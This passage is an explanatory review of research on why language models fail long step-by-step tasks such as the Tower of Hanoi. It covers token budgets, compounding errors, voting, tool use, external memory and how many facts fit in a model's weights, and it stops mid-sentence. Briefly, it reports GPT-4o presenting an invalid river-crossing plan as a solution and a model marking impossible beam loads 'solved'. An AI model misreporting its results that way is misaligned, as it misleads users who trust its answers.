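The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and n disks of different sizes, which start on the first peg with the largest at the bottom. The player moves the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. To free the largest disk, the player has to move the other n − 1 disks out of the way, and later has to move them all again to put them on top of it. The least number of moves therefore roughly doubles with each disk:

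M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1

Three disks need 7 moves, ten need 1,023 and fifteen need 32,767.

Shojaee and colleagues used three other puzzles. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers on a line swap places. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. Blocks World involves restacking blocks. The researchers could make each puzzle harder by adding pieces without changing the rules, and a simulator checked every move.

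The study tested Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 and ordinary model V3, OpenAI's o3-mini, and a smaller model derived from R1. Each model gave 25 replies per puzzle size, with up to 64,000 tokens per reply and no tools. The ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models on the easiest puzzles, the reasoning models did better on medium ones, and every model scored zero on hard ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to fall sharply at seven or eight disks. R1 succeeded in 18% of its attempts with eight disks and none with nine.

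The researchers then put the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi into the prompt, so that the model only had to carry it out. The model's accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. They found the same for Checker Jumping, but that test is weaker. The algorithm they supplied is a search that tries every legal move and backtracks from dead ends, so the model still had to find the solution.

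The limits on a single forward pass do not explain the failure on the Tower of Hanoi, because a model could in principle work out each move from its number, without following the earlier moves. For instance, move 12 is 1100 in binary, which ends in two zeros, so it moves the third-smallest disk. Each disk always travels around the pegs in the same direction, so the move number also determines where the disk goes.

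### Room for the answer

A written solution has to fit into the reply. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that Claude Opus largely wrote, counted about ten tokens per move:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the full list |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

With 64,000 tokens, a model cannot write out the solution for 13 disks, however well it reasons. Shojaee and colleagues accepted this and removed sizes above 12 from their results. But accuracy collapsed at seven to nine disks, where the list of moves takes a few thousand tokens. Lawsen concedes this is well below the limit and suggests the models chose to stop early. The evidence for this is a replication on Twitter in which a model wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long.

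Breaking off early may explain some replies, but not the typical one, because a list that is merely cut short contains no wrong moves. Shojaee and colleagues found that the first wrong move came around move 40 or 50 out of 255 with eight disks, and around move 100 out of 1,023 with ten.

As the puzzles grew, the models at first wrote longer chains of thought, then shorter ones near the point where their accuracy collapsed, though they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues interpret this decline as a limit on how reasoning scales. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which re-ran the puzzle on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, interprets it as the model giving up on a task it is unlikely to finish. The token counts are consistent with both interpretations.

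Lawsen's other objection was correct. With a three-seat boat, River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs, and the original study had counted these cases as failures. Shojaee and colleagues dropped them too. They point out that most models had already failed with three pairs, which takes 11 crossings to solve. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake by the fourth crossing of that puzzle, although it could make 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi. The number of moves is therefore a poor way to compare the difficulty of different puzzles.

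### A program in place of the list

Lawsen also asked four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Accuracy was very high and the answers took fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for a reliable figure. Such a program is short. In Python it could be:

```
def hanoi(n, start, spare, goal):
    if n > 0:
        hanoi(n - 1, start, goal, spare)
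        print(n, start, goal)
        hanoi(n - 1, spare, start, goal)
```

The program is the same length for 15 disks as for 50. It is a standard textbook program, so writing it shows that a model knows the method, not that it can follow the method for 32,767 moves. Lawsen's result fits with the Apple finding that supplying the algorithm didn't help. Both suggest that the models knew what to do but could not do it reliably in text.

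Shojaee and colleagues defend the ban on tools by comparing it to a calculus exam, where the teacher already has the answer and wants to see whether the student understands. That is a fair reason to test a model without tools, but it gives no grounds for predicting what the same model will do with a computer. They also ask how a model that cannot carry out long sequences of steps could be trusted to write complex code, but in the Tower of Hanoi the models wrote correct code for sizes at which their lists of moves were wrong.

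Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, call the difference an "agentic gap". They tested River Crossing rather than the Tower of Hanoi. Without tools, OpenAI's o4-mini failed with five pairs and a three-seat boat, and sometimes wrote that solvable puzzles were logically impossible. When they could run Python, o4-mini and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without reasoning training, both solved the five-pair puzzle. They usually wrote a program that explored all positions reachable in one crossing, then two, and so on.

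Another test used 20 pairs and a four-seat boat. o4-mini simulated its first plan in Python, found that it failed, and replaced it with one that worked. GPT-4o ran a faulty plan and presented the invalid result as a solution.

Khan and colleagues describe this as success far beyond the point where the model had failed in text, but the larger puzzle is not clearly harder. With four seats, one pair can ferry the other 19 pairs across one at a time, in 37 crossings, and nobody is separated from their agent. The five-pair case is the better comparison, since only the tool changed. The evidence is three shared ChatGPT conversations, which cannot show how often either model would succeed.

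### Strategies that fit a token budget

In *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, Lin and Xu (2025) offer a theory of what a model gains from running programs. Their first theorem shows that a tool can make some solutions likely that are practically impossible in text. It concerns a problem whose solution needs the output of a black box, which assigns a random but fixed string of m bits to each input. A model that can query the box gets the string, while a model without access has to guess it and succeeds with probability 2⁻ᵐ, or about 10⁻⁷⁷ for 256 bits.

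This theorem covers information that enters from outside, such as a second reading of the source in the relay, but not ordinary calculation, where nothing is secret. The black box stands in for hash functions, which turn any input into a random-looking string. But the algorithms for hash functions are public, and a model could compute a hash in writing, given enough steps.

The second theorem is more relevant to the Hanoi dispute. Lin and Xu count a strategy as feasible within a budget of B tokens if the model has some chance of carrying it out in at most B tokens, including the prompt, the model's writing and the tools' output. Written reasoning that works through a loop gets longer with each repetition, while the program for the loop stays about the same length. For any budget, there is a problem size at which the written reasoning no longer fits but the program still does. Adding tools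 never makes a feasible strategy infeasible, because the model can choose not to use them.

Since tool output counts towards the budget, the program has to save the moves to a file or pass them directly to the simulator. Printing the moves for 15 disks into the context would take up the same 327,670 tokens as before. The limit on what can go through the context still holds, and the agent succeeds by keeping the list of moves out of the context.

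To test the theory, Lin and Xu trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, to use a Python interpreter on 10,000 maths problems. They compared it with the model working in text, counting a problem as solved if any of 256 attempts was right. Of 512 difficult competition problems, 15.4% were solvable only with the tool and 1.8% only without it. In theory, no problem should be solvable only without the tool, but training changes which solutions a model tends to write, and the model with the tool may have missed a few problems by chance.

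The text-only model in this comparison appears to be the original Qwen3-8B, so some of the gain could come from the extra training. Lin and Xu cite earlier work in which such training without tools eventually lowered scores on this kind of measure, which makes that explanation less likely. The tool also helped by about 9 percentage points on problems that a Gemini model had rated least suited to computation. When Lin and Xu rewarded the model for running code earlier, average calls per problem rose from 1.3 to 3.3, but accuracy on a 2025 competition exam stayed the same.

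### Errors that compound

Even when there is room for a long solution, one mistake can spoil it, as with the 1,000 swaps of five objects. With an error probability of e per step and no corrections, the chance that all n steps are right is

(1 − e)ⁿ

At one error per million steps, the chance of completing a million steps without an error is about 37%. Khan and colleagues calculate that a model with 99.99% accuracy per move would solve the 13-disk puzzle only 44% of the time.

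A constant error rate can produce a collapse that looks sudden, because each added disk doubles the number of moves. At one error per 100 moves, the chance of a perfect solution is 28% with seven disks, 8% with eight and 0.6% with nine. This is close to where the Apple models failed. The formula above predicts an abrupt collapse for any model with a fixed error rate, however it reasons. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) gives this formula for the Tower of Hanoi, but treats an abrupt collapse as a sign that a model relies on pattern matching rather than genuine algorithmic reasoning.

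The fit is not exact. An error rate of 1% would mean a 73% success rate with five disks, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect. It also sometimes failed before move 50 with 12 disks, though it got past move 100 with ten. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) reports a cleaner test. The model had to give the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle whose disks had randomly assigned labels, so it could not recite a memorised solution. Accuracy fell with the number of moves requested, and the curve matched a mathematical model in which small random errors accumulate.

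Models normally pick each token partly at random. To try to rule out chance as the cause of the collapse, Shojaee and colleagues made R1 always pick the most likely token. It still collapsed, at eight disks instead of nine, so random token choice was not the main problem. But the formula doesn't depend on that kind of randomness, because a model can also get a particular move wrong every time.

The formula applies only if nobody checks the work along the way. In the Apple study, the simulator checked the list of moves only after it was finished. Suppose software instead checked each move and had the model retry the ones it rejected. If the model made one error per 100 moves and the check missed one error in 10,000, about one wrong move per million would get through. The check must use something other than the chain itself, such as the rules of the puzzle or a fresh answer to the same question.

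### A million moves without a mistake

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used fresh answers. They gave the 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, to gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without reasoning training and, in this experiment, without tools. For each move:

1. The software started a new call containing a strategy for the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move.
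2. The model replied with the next move and the position that would result.
3. The software discarded any reply that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens.
4. It repeated the call until one answer was three votes ahead of every other, and passed the resulting position to the next step.

The system made every move correctly. Its reliability comes from the voting rule. If a reply is right with probability p, and all wrong replies agree with each other (the worst case), the right answer is the first to lead by k votes with probability

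1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

Meyerson and colleagues found error rates of around one in 1,000 for short replies. At that rate the formula gives:

| Lead required | Chance that a step goes wrong | Chance that all 1,048,575 steps are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 1 in 1,000 | Less than 10⁻⁴⁵⁵ |
| 2 votes | About 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 votes | About 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

The lead needed for a given reliability grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the cost per step rises only slightly as tasks get longer.

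Voting works only if the replies' errors are independent and no wrong answer is more likely than the right one. Otherwise more votes only confirm the mistake. When Meyerson and colleagues ran 10,000 randomly chosen steps twice, no step was wrong both times. In the full run, however, one step took 18 rounds. The first two replies were also both wrong more often than expected by chance, unless the software discarded suspicious replies. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, so the length limit mattered.

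Starting fresh for each move also kept earlier text from interfering. The error rate per move hardly changed as the researchers added disks. *LEAD* (2026) compares this approach with a less extreme one, in which the model makes as many moves as it can, then restarts from the position it has reached.

The result shows that a model with an error rate of one in 1,000 can be part of a system that completes a million steps. It does not contradict the Apple finding, which was about single replies. The software counted the votes and stored the positions of the disks between calls, which gave the system a small external memory. Neither job required the software to know the rules of the puzzle. Lin and Xu's fixed budget did not apply, because each move had a new budget. But the researchers supplied the strategy and the division into steps. They acknowledge that an ordinary program could solve the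 puzzle, which they used only to test reliability.

### Newer models

These 2025 scores are out of date. Utsho and colleagues tested both older and newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles, one of which was the Tower of Hanoi. They still found that accuracy fell sharply, often by more than 50%, beyond a size that depends on the puzzle. Their study does not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, so neither their thresholds nor Apple's eight disks can be taken as the limit of current models.

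Measuring scores in disks also understates progress. Under the compounding formula, a model that makes a tenth as many errors can list solutions about ten times as long, but this raises its score by only three or four disks.

### What tools do not fix

A computer runs whatever program the model gives it, including a wrong one, as GPT-4o's faulty plan for 20 pairs showed. Khan and colleagues describe an exhaustive search of that puzzle as infeasible. With 40 people on either of two banks and the boat on either side, there are about 2 trillion arrangements. But the pairs are interchangeable, so a program only needs to track how many pairs are in each of four situations: both on the left bank, both on the right, or split in one of two ways. That leaves 1,771 combinations, or 3,542 with the boat, which a laptop could search in moments if whoever writes the program notices this shortcut.

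Correct calculation does not guarantee a sensible answer either. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, asked 12 models about steel beams, some loaded beyond the point of collapse. In ten separate questions about the limits of beams and the speeds at which spinning disks burst, Claude Opus 5 calculated every limit precisely. Yet it rejected only one of 20 overloaded beams, and in some replies it stated that the load was too high but still marked the problem "solved". A better calculator might not have helped, because Opus 5 could already calculate the limits. When asked only whether a load was possible, it rejected every overloaded beam in a new set. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra rejected all 20 of the original overloaded beams even when asked for full answers, so not all current models have this weakness.

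Some tasks have no short program. A five-line program can generate the moves of the Tower of Hanoi because they follow a simple rule, but most long lists don't follow one. There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one in 1,000 strings of n bits can come from a program more than 10 bits shorter than the string. Being able to write loops doesn't help an agent copy out a list of random numbers that exists only on paper.

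Many office tasks need a separate judgement for each item. A program of a few lines can sort 10,000 customer letters by what the writer wants if it calls a model for each one, but the model still has to read every letter. With an error rate of 1%, it would misfile about 100. These errors add up rather than compound, since one misread letter does not affect the next. Voting would remove the careless mistakes, but not those where the model misunderstands the same phrase every time.

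## A fixed model with an external memory

In the 20-disk experiment, every call to the model started from scratch, so software had to store the positions of the disks between calls. Theorists of computation have long studied how much such storage adds to a fixed machine. The answer depends on whether the storage can grow and, in practice, on how the machine reads it.

A model running on real hardware holds its internal state in some number of bits, B, so it has at most 2ᴮ configurations. If the weights are fixed and the model always picks the most likely token, its current configuration and the next input symbol determine its next configuration, so it is a finite-state machine. If the input has more symbols than the machine has configurations, the machine must repeat a configuration, and its internal state is then identical at both points in the input.

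Recurrent models such as Mamba fit this description because they compress everything they have read into a state of fixed size. A transformer without outside storage fits it too, because its context window is finite. A window of 256,000 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 131,072 (17 bits per token) holds at most 4.35 million bits, or 544 kilobytes.

### Finite tools and an unbounded tape

Zubić, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?*, examine two kinds of tool. They treat the model as a controller that reads its input once and then, at each step, writes output, sends a command to a tool, or stops.

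The simpler kind of tool has a finite memory, and its commands and replies come from fixed lists. A somewhat larger controller can replace such a tool by tracking both the tool's state and its own. If the original controller is in state 5 and the tool is in state 3, the larger controller is in state (5, 3) and computes the tool's reply itself. If the tool has M possible memory states, this takes at most log₂ M extra bits of state, plus a constant. The combined system is still a finite-state machine, so the tool adds no new kind of computational power.

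An external memory can still add a lot of capacity. M counts states rather than bits, so absorbing a one-gigabyte store takes 8 billion bits, about 1,800 times the capacity of the context window above. Every physical disk is finite, so by this theorem an agent with a disk and other finite tools is still a finite-state machine. The same is true of a laptop, so knowing that either is a finite-state machine tells us little about which practical tasks it can do.

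The other kind of tool is a tape that never runs out, like that of a Turing machine. The controller can read the current cell, write to it, or move one cell left or right. To imitate a given Turing machine, it repeats three steps:

1. It reads the symbol in the current cell.
2. It looks up what the Turing machine would do with that symbol in its current state.
3. It writes the new symbol, moves if necessary, and remembers the new state.

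The controller only has to remember the Turing machine's state, one symbol and its place in the loop. For a Turing machine with 100 states and three tape symbols, Zubić and colleagues need at most 702 controller states, which fit into 10 bits. With the tape, this controller can do whatever the Turing machine does, however much storage the machine uses. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning that they can run any program, so a small fixed controller with an unbounded tape can be Turing complete, or able to compute anything a computer can.

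Comparing two strings shows what the tape contributes. The input is two n-bit strings with a separator between them, and the controller must report whether they match. Without a tool it needs at least 2ⁿ states, one for each possible first string. If two different first strings, say 010 and 011, left it in the same state, it would give the same answer for both when 011 came next, although only one pair matches. With the tape, one controller of constant size can handle every n. It marks a bit of the first string, stores the bit in its state, moves to the corresponding bit of the second string, compares the two, and goes back for the next.

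It takes only n bits to encode 2ⁿ states, so the gap between 2ⁿ states and a constant is smaller than it sounds. In essence, the theorem is that a controller without a tool has to remember the first string, while one with a tape can reread it.

### Where the memory went

Zubić and colleagues separately count the controller's internal state, its fixed description, the tape cells in use, and the number of tool calls. Only the internal state stays small. They stress that the tape moves working memory elsewhere and does not eliminate it. In the comparison of two 1,000-bit strings, the set-up copies 2,001 symbols from the input onto the tape before the controller sends its first command. The controller can therefore read the source again, like the second reading in the relay. As with the tape that fuelled the information engines, leaving this tape out of the count makes the device look more powerful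 than it is.

Using the tape also takes time, and the theorems do not limit how much. For 1,000-bit strings, the mark-and-compare procedure takes about 2 million steps, or about 6 million tool calls at three per step. At ten calls a second, it would run for about a week. The number of steps must grow roughly as n² for any single-tape procedure, where n is the string length. With a second tape, the controller could copy the first string onto it, rewind and compare the two strings side by side in about 3,000 steps.

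Another of their results shows how far relocation can go. Without outside storage, a model that imitates a K-state machine by making one linear update per input symbol needs a state of exactly K − 1 numbers in the worst case. With the tape, about log K bits of state are enough, but the machine's description, about K log K bits long, must then be part of the model's fixed parameters, and the controller copies it onto the tape before starting work.

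These theorems concern what some controller can do when every step is exact. They do not show that training would find that controller, or that the controller would tolerate a tool that sometimes fails. They also do not classify tools between the two extremes, such as a stack, which returns only the most recently stored item. Textbook results show that a finite controller reading its input once can use a stack to check whether one string is the mirror image of another, but not whether it is a copy.

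### Oracles and interaction

The result for finite tools also depends on how the tool gets its starting memory. Zubić and colleagues require the tool to process the input one symbol at a time, as a finite-state machine would. If an arbitrary process could set the memory after seeing the whole input, a single bit could hold the answer to any yes-or-no question, including questions that no computer can answer, and the controller would only have to read it. Anyone assessing a claim that a small tool transformed a model therefore needs to know who set up the tool and whether they had seen the question. A tool that forgets everything between calls can also fall outside the theorem if it accepts commands of any length, because it could do unlimited work on one command.

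In 1939, Alan Turing considered the extreme case of a machine that could consult an "oracle" for answers to questions that no machine could solve. He said only that the oracle could not be a machine. The standard example of such a question is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop. No program can answer this correctly in every case, and the proof uses the same kind of self-contradiction as the time hierarchy theorem.

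In 1997 the computer scientist Peter Wegner claimed that interaction is more powerful than algorithms. An algorithm in the classical sense takes an input, computes and stops, while an interactive system keeps receiving inputs that may depend on what it has already done. Wegner and Dina Goldin later argued that such systems go beyond the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can compute anything that a mechanical procedure can. *The Library Theorem* (Mainen, 2026) cites this work approvingly and counts an agent that reads and writes files as an interactive machine.

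Michael Prasse and Peter Rittgen replied in 1998 that Wegner's notion of computability differed from the classical one, and that Church's thesis still held. An agent whose tools follow computable rules, as file systems, search indexes and code interpreters do, is still a program, so it cannot decide the halting problem.

Randomness does not let the system answer more kinds of yes-or-no questions either, though a coin-flipping tool can produce sequences that no program could predict. If a system with such a tool answered every question of some kind correctly with a probability of at least two-thirds, an ordinary program could also answer them all by following every possible result of the flips and taking the majority answer.

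Interaction brings in information. A booking system may receive a request for seat 12A at noon, which no program could have worked out from the morning's data alone. This inflow is consistent with the data processing inequality and does not make the halting problem any easier.

### What a fixed state can recall

For tasks that depend on earlier text, a store is useful only if the model cannot hold everything itself. Zhou (2026), in *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling*, derives a limit on how much a fixed state can hold. The test is a list of pairs, each consisting of a key and a value, like the names and extension numbers in an office directory. Keys and values are single tokens picked at random from a vocabulary of V tokens, and no key appears twice. After reading the list, the model gets one key and has to produce its value. If the state has q bits and the model may be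 wrong with probability ε, the number of pairs it can recall is at most

n ≤ q / ((1 − ε) log₂ V − 1)

A random value contains log₂ V bits. Fano's inequality gives the least information about the value that an answer with error rate ε must carry, and the denominator is slightly lower than this minimum. By the data processing inequality, the answer cannot carry more information about the value than the state did. Because the values are independent, the minimums for n pairs add up, and their total cannot exceed q.

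Suppose the state has a million bits (125 kilobytes), the vocabulary has 131,072 tokens and the model may be wrong 10% of the time. The denominator is 0.9 × 17 − 1 = 14.3, so the limit is about 69,900 pairs. Each pair takes three tokens, counting a marker before the key, so that many pairs make a list of about 210,000 tokens, and a longer list does not raise the limit.

Zhou presents this as a conflict between three properties: a fixed amount of computation per token, a fixed state size, and recall that grows in proportion to the length of the input. But the proof doesn't use the first property, so the conflict is between the other two.

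Zhou concludes in the same paper that external memory doesn't avoid the limit. If the store counts as part of the state, the state grows with the input. Otherwise, retrieval takes extra computation, and in Zhou's example the model scans the whole input again for every question. An index would make this rescanning unnecessary. Zhou uses a hash table to show that full recall is possible with a growing state. Finding an entry in the table takes about the same time however many entries there are, and the same table could be stored outside the model. A model with a fixed state could then answer questions about a list of any length in roughly constant time per question. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the model and its store together do not have a fixed size.

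Zhou's experiments are a weak test of the formula. Zhou trained small two-layer models, and those with a fixed-size state recalled fewer than 0.1% of the pairs that the formula allowed. But the vocabulary had only 32 tokens, so no list could contain more than 32 different keys. The formula allowed 18,724 pairs for one of the Mamba models, so even a perfect model would have reached only 0.17% of that limit. The comparison between designs is more informative. On sequences of 64 tokens, a transformer, whose state grows with the text, recalled 16 pairs, while the models with a fixed-size state recalled between one and four.

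### Learning to use a memory tool

A fixed state also limits what a model can write. Malach, Saremi and colleagues (2025), in *To Infinity and Beyond*, consider tasks where the number of likely answers grows with the size of the problem, such as adding two n-digit numbers. After reading the question, a fixed-state model is in one of its 2ᴮ configurations, and everything it writes depends on that configuration. Once there are many more likely answers than configurations, the model must get some answers wrong. A chain of thought adds power to a transformer, which can look back at the text, but it doesn't remove the limit for a recurrent model, which reads its own writing into the same fixed state. A single tool call doesn't remove the limit either, because the result also has to fit into that state.

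Malach and colleagues prove that the limit disappears if the model can call a memory tool repeatedly. They also prove that, for any task a computer can do, a simple learning method can solve problems far longer than those it trained on, given enough examples. But the method works by matching strings in those examples, which must show the right sequence of tool calls for the task. The researchers therefore supply the algorithm through the examples.

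In the experiments, the models learned long addition by using a tool to move pointers along the digits and read one digit at a time. Mamba models trained on numbers of up to five digits added 1,000-digit numbers perfectly. A transformer trained the same way failed on numbers much longer than those it had trained on. Models trained without the tool, or with only one call to it, showed little or no ability to add longer numbers.

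This agrees with the theorem but does not test it. A state of a million bits has enough configurations for sums of about 300,000 digits, so a shortage of configurations is unlikely to explain failures on sums a few dozen digits long. It is more likely that the tool helps because it makes each step look the same however long the numbers are.

The method worked less well on the Tower of Hanoi. In the best of ten training runs, a Mamba model trained on up to eight disks solved 49% of 12-disk puzzles, whose solutions are 16 times as long. None of the other designs got past eight disks.

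### Reading what the store holds

A store can hold everything the model needs and the model can still miss some of it. Khan and Lipizzi (2026), in *Memory in the Loop*, gave four OpenAI models, from GPT-5 nano to GPT-5.5, a six-turn conversation about planning a trip. The user stated five requirements early on, such as being vegetarian, and asked for all of them at the end. The software showed the model only the last four messages, so by then the requirements were out of view. Each model had the conversation five times under each of five conditions:

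| Condition | Requirements recalled, out of 5 (range of the four models' averages) |
|---|---|
| No memory | 0 |
| No memory, but told that earlier messages disappear | 0 |
| Told to restate all requirements in every reply | 5.0 |
| Tools for saving notes and searching them | 3.6–4.8 |
| The same tools, with software blocking duplicate notes | 4.8–5.0 |

The store kept all 244 notes that the models saved. But a model that can't see its earlier notes tends to save the same thing again, and some requirements were saved four times in different words. The models searched the store once per conversation, and the search returned at most eight notes. Duplicates took up some of those places. All 18 missing requirements came from runs in which the store held 11 or more notes.

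In every run, the final answer contained exactly the requirements that appeared in the notes the search returned. Because the model could not see the conversation, the data processing inequality meant that its answer could not contain more information about the requirements than the search results did, however complete the store was.

To remove duplicates, the software compared each new note with the most similar one in the store and silently skipped it if the two were close enough. This recovered most of the missing requirements, although the search had not changed. It could not help when a model failed to save a requirement in the first place. In a later repeat of the experiment, GPT-5 nano sometimes saved the requirements and then never searched for them.

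Restating everything worked perfectly in this small test, but it adds the restated text to every reply, which raises the cost. In a 25-turn version, restating cost 23% to 58% more than having no memory, while the store with duplicates blocked cost 0% to 26% more. Yusuf Khan develops the store software used in the experiments, so the cost comparison needs independent confirmation.

A slow store can also cause mistakes. In another experiment, Khan and Lipizzi had models sort through 24 security alerts, 12 of them reworded duplicates. Before each investigation, software checked the store for an earlier one, but these checks could take at most 100 milliseconds per turn. With a store in the same process, which answers in about a tenth of a millisecond, the models repeated no investigations. With an added delay of 110 milliseconds per check, no check could finish within the limit, and the models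 repeated an average of 7.2 investigations out of a possible 12. This result depends largely on the time limit chosen. Loading the stored notes once at the start of each turn cut the repeats to about 0.5.

### Finding the right page

Returning more than eight notes would have been enough for a store of 17, but not for one with a million pages. Mainen treats the context window as a page and counts how many pages a model must read to find an item. If the pages are in random order, the average for N pages is (N + 1)/2. With an index in which each entry page points to b others, the number is at most

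⌈log_b N⌉ + 1

because each step narrows the search by a factor of b. For a million pages and b = 100, that is 4 pages instead of about 500,000. The difference grows if an agent keeps adding to its own notes. An agent that writes one page at each of 1,000 steps, and looks up one page each time, would read about 250,000 pages in total without an index and at most 3,000 with one.

Mainen tested this by asking GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to look up random strings in a store with ten items per page. With 500 items in random order, it read a median of 21 pages without a table of contents and one page with it. Sorting the pages without a table of contents did not help, because the model lost its place when it tried to halve the search range at each step. The stronger GPT-5.4 could do this, and needed five pages. When Mainen scrambled the table of contents so that it pointed to the wrong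 pages, GPT-4o-mini found the right answer in 58% of trials, compared with 94% when it had no table.

The one-page figure does not include reading the table of contents, which gets longer as the store grows. A lookup with the table took about 840 tokens in total for 50 items and 5,950 for 2,000, while searching 2,000 items without the table took 914,000.

GPT-4o-mini did much worse when the store held encyclopedia entries and the table of contents had two levels. With 200 entries, it answered only 27% of questions correctly. In 22 of 30 trials it used up its 100,000-token budget, usually without opening any page of entries. Mainen attributes this to the model recognising the subject and answering from its training instead of looking the answers up. The same two-level design worked without error on a list of plain numbers.

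With a single table of contents, the model answered every question about the same 200 entries correctly, so familiar content cannot be the whole explanation. The tests with GPT-5.4 used only random strings, so they don't show whether stronger models make the same mistake. Mainen recommends using language models to build an index, where knowing the subject helps, and leaving lookups to ordinary software.

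## Facts stored in weights and facts looked up

A model can answer a question about an encyclopedia entry without opening the page if training has stored the relevant fact in its weights. The weights can hold only a limited number of facts, by a counting argument.

### Counting the possible models

Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, give the argument for facts that consist of a name, an attribute and a value, such as "Thierry de Sienne, birthplace, Germany". If a model has P parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) and each takes up b bits, the weights have at most 2^(bP) possible settings, and each setting gives one fixed list of answers. If there are more possible sets of facts than settings, some sets match no setting, and for those sets no training method can find weights that answer every question correctly.

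The biographies that Houliston and colleagues invented for their experiments show the size of the limit. Each person has one of 7 birthplaces, 16,800 birth dates, 213 addresses and 100 occupations, which allows about 2.5 billion different records, or 31.2 bits per person. For N people the model needs

P ≥ 31.2 × N / b

parameters, or about two per person at 16 bits each. The theorem only guarantees that some set of biographies won't fit, but a model that falls short of the limit misses nearly all of them. If the weights are 10 bits short, they can match fewer than one in 1,000 of the possible sets.

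The limit applies to arbitrary facts, where knowing one doesn't help with another. Houliston and colleagues also made biographies in which relatives tended to share a birthplace, address and occupation. When this tendency was stronger, a smaller model could learn the biographies.

### Bits per parameter

A parameter that takes up 16 bits on disk holds fewer than 16 bits of facts. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much it holds by training small transformers on random strings. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. Random strings have no pattern to learn, so a model can predict one better than chance only by having stored it. The better a model predicts a string, the fewer bits a standard compression method needs to encode it. The total number of bits saved across the dataset rose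 as the dataset grew, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a billion parameters can store 450 megabytes, although its weights take up 2 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Doubling the precision to 32 bits raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. Morris and colleagues describe their measurements as lower bounds on capacity, because training doesn't necessarily find the best weights.

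Other experiments gave lower figures. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) reports 2 bits per parameter for facts that the model can retrieve and use, even when each parameter takes up only 8 bits. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the procedure of Morris and colleagues with a different family of very small transformers and found 0.78. In all three, capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. For a model with a billion parameters, the figures give:

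| Source of the figure | Bits per parameter | Capacity | Invented biographies that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | 0.78 | 98 MB | 25 million |
| *Physics of Language Models* | 2 | 250 MB | 64 million |
| Morris and colleagues | 3.6 | 450 MB | 115 million |
| Counting limit at 16 bits | 16 | 2,000 MB | 512 million |

The last column counts only the values, not any room the model needs to recognise the names. Only the last row is a proven limit. The other rows are results from particular training runs, and a better training method could raise them.

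*Physics of Language Models* estimates that a 7-billion-parameter model can store 14 billion bits of knowledge, more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain combined. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that memorising all of Wikidata, a larger public database of facts, would take about a trillion parameters.

Models devote more of their capacity to some topics than to others. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) tested 38 models' recall of scholarly references and found that it depended on both the model's size and how much of the training data concerned the topic. For obscure topics, models invented references from a template. For well-covered topics, recall was already near its ceiling, and larger models mainly improved on less cited work. A formula based on size and coverage explained about 60% of the variation among the 16 models used to fit it, leaving about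 40% unexplained.

### A small circuit that looks things up

Shrinking a model harms its memory for facts more than its ability to use text it is given. *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (Jin, Clement and colleagues, 2023) found that removing more than 30% of a model's parameters significantly reduced its recall of facts from training, while removing 60% to 70% largely preserved skills such as finding an answer in a long context.

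The second theorem of Houliston and colleagues takes this to the extreme. They prove that a transformer with at most eight layers can answer questions about any number of people if it can query a database. It works in four steps:

1. It recognises from the wording of the question which attribute the user wants.
2. It writes the fixed part of the query for that attribute, such as "FIND birthplace FOR".
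3. It copies the name from the question.
4. When the database returns a value, it copies the name and the value into an answer.

The number of parameters grows at most with the square of the number of attributes, and doesn't depend on how many names or values there are. The circuit doesn't need to store "Germany" in its weights, because it only copies the word from one part of the context to another. The proof assumes that questions follow fixed templates, that questions and answers stay below a certain length, and that the database is always right.

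The database still needs 31.2 bits per person, so the counting argument holds for the model and database together, as it does for the model alone. Adding a million people now takes about 4 megabytes of disk space instead of a larger model.

### Training with and without the database

To test both theorems, Houliston and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with between 2,000 and 600,000 parameters. Some had to answer directly, and others had to write a query first. For each number of facts, the researchers looked for the smallest model that recalled at least 95%. Without the database, the results roughly followed

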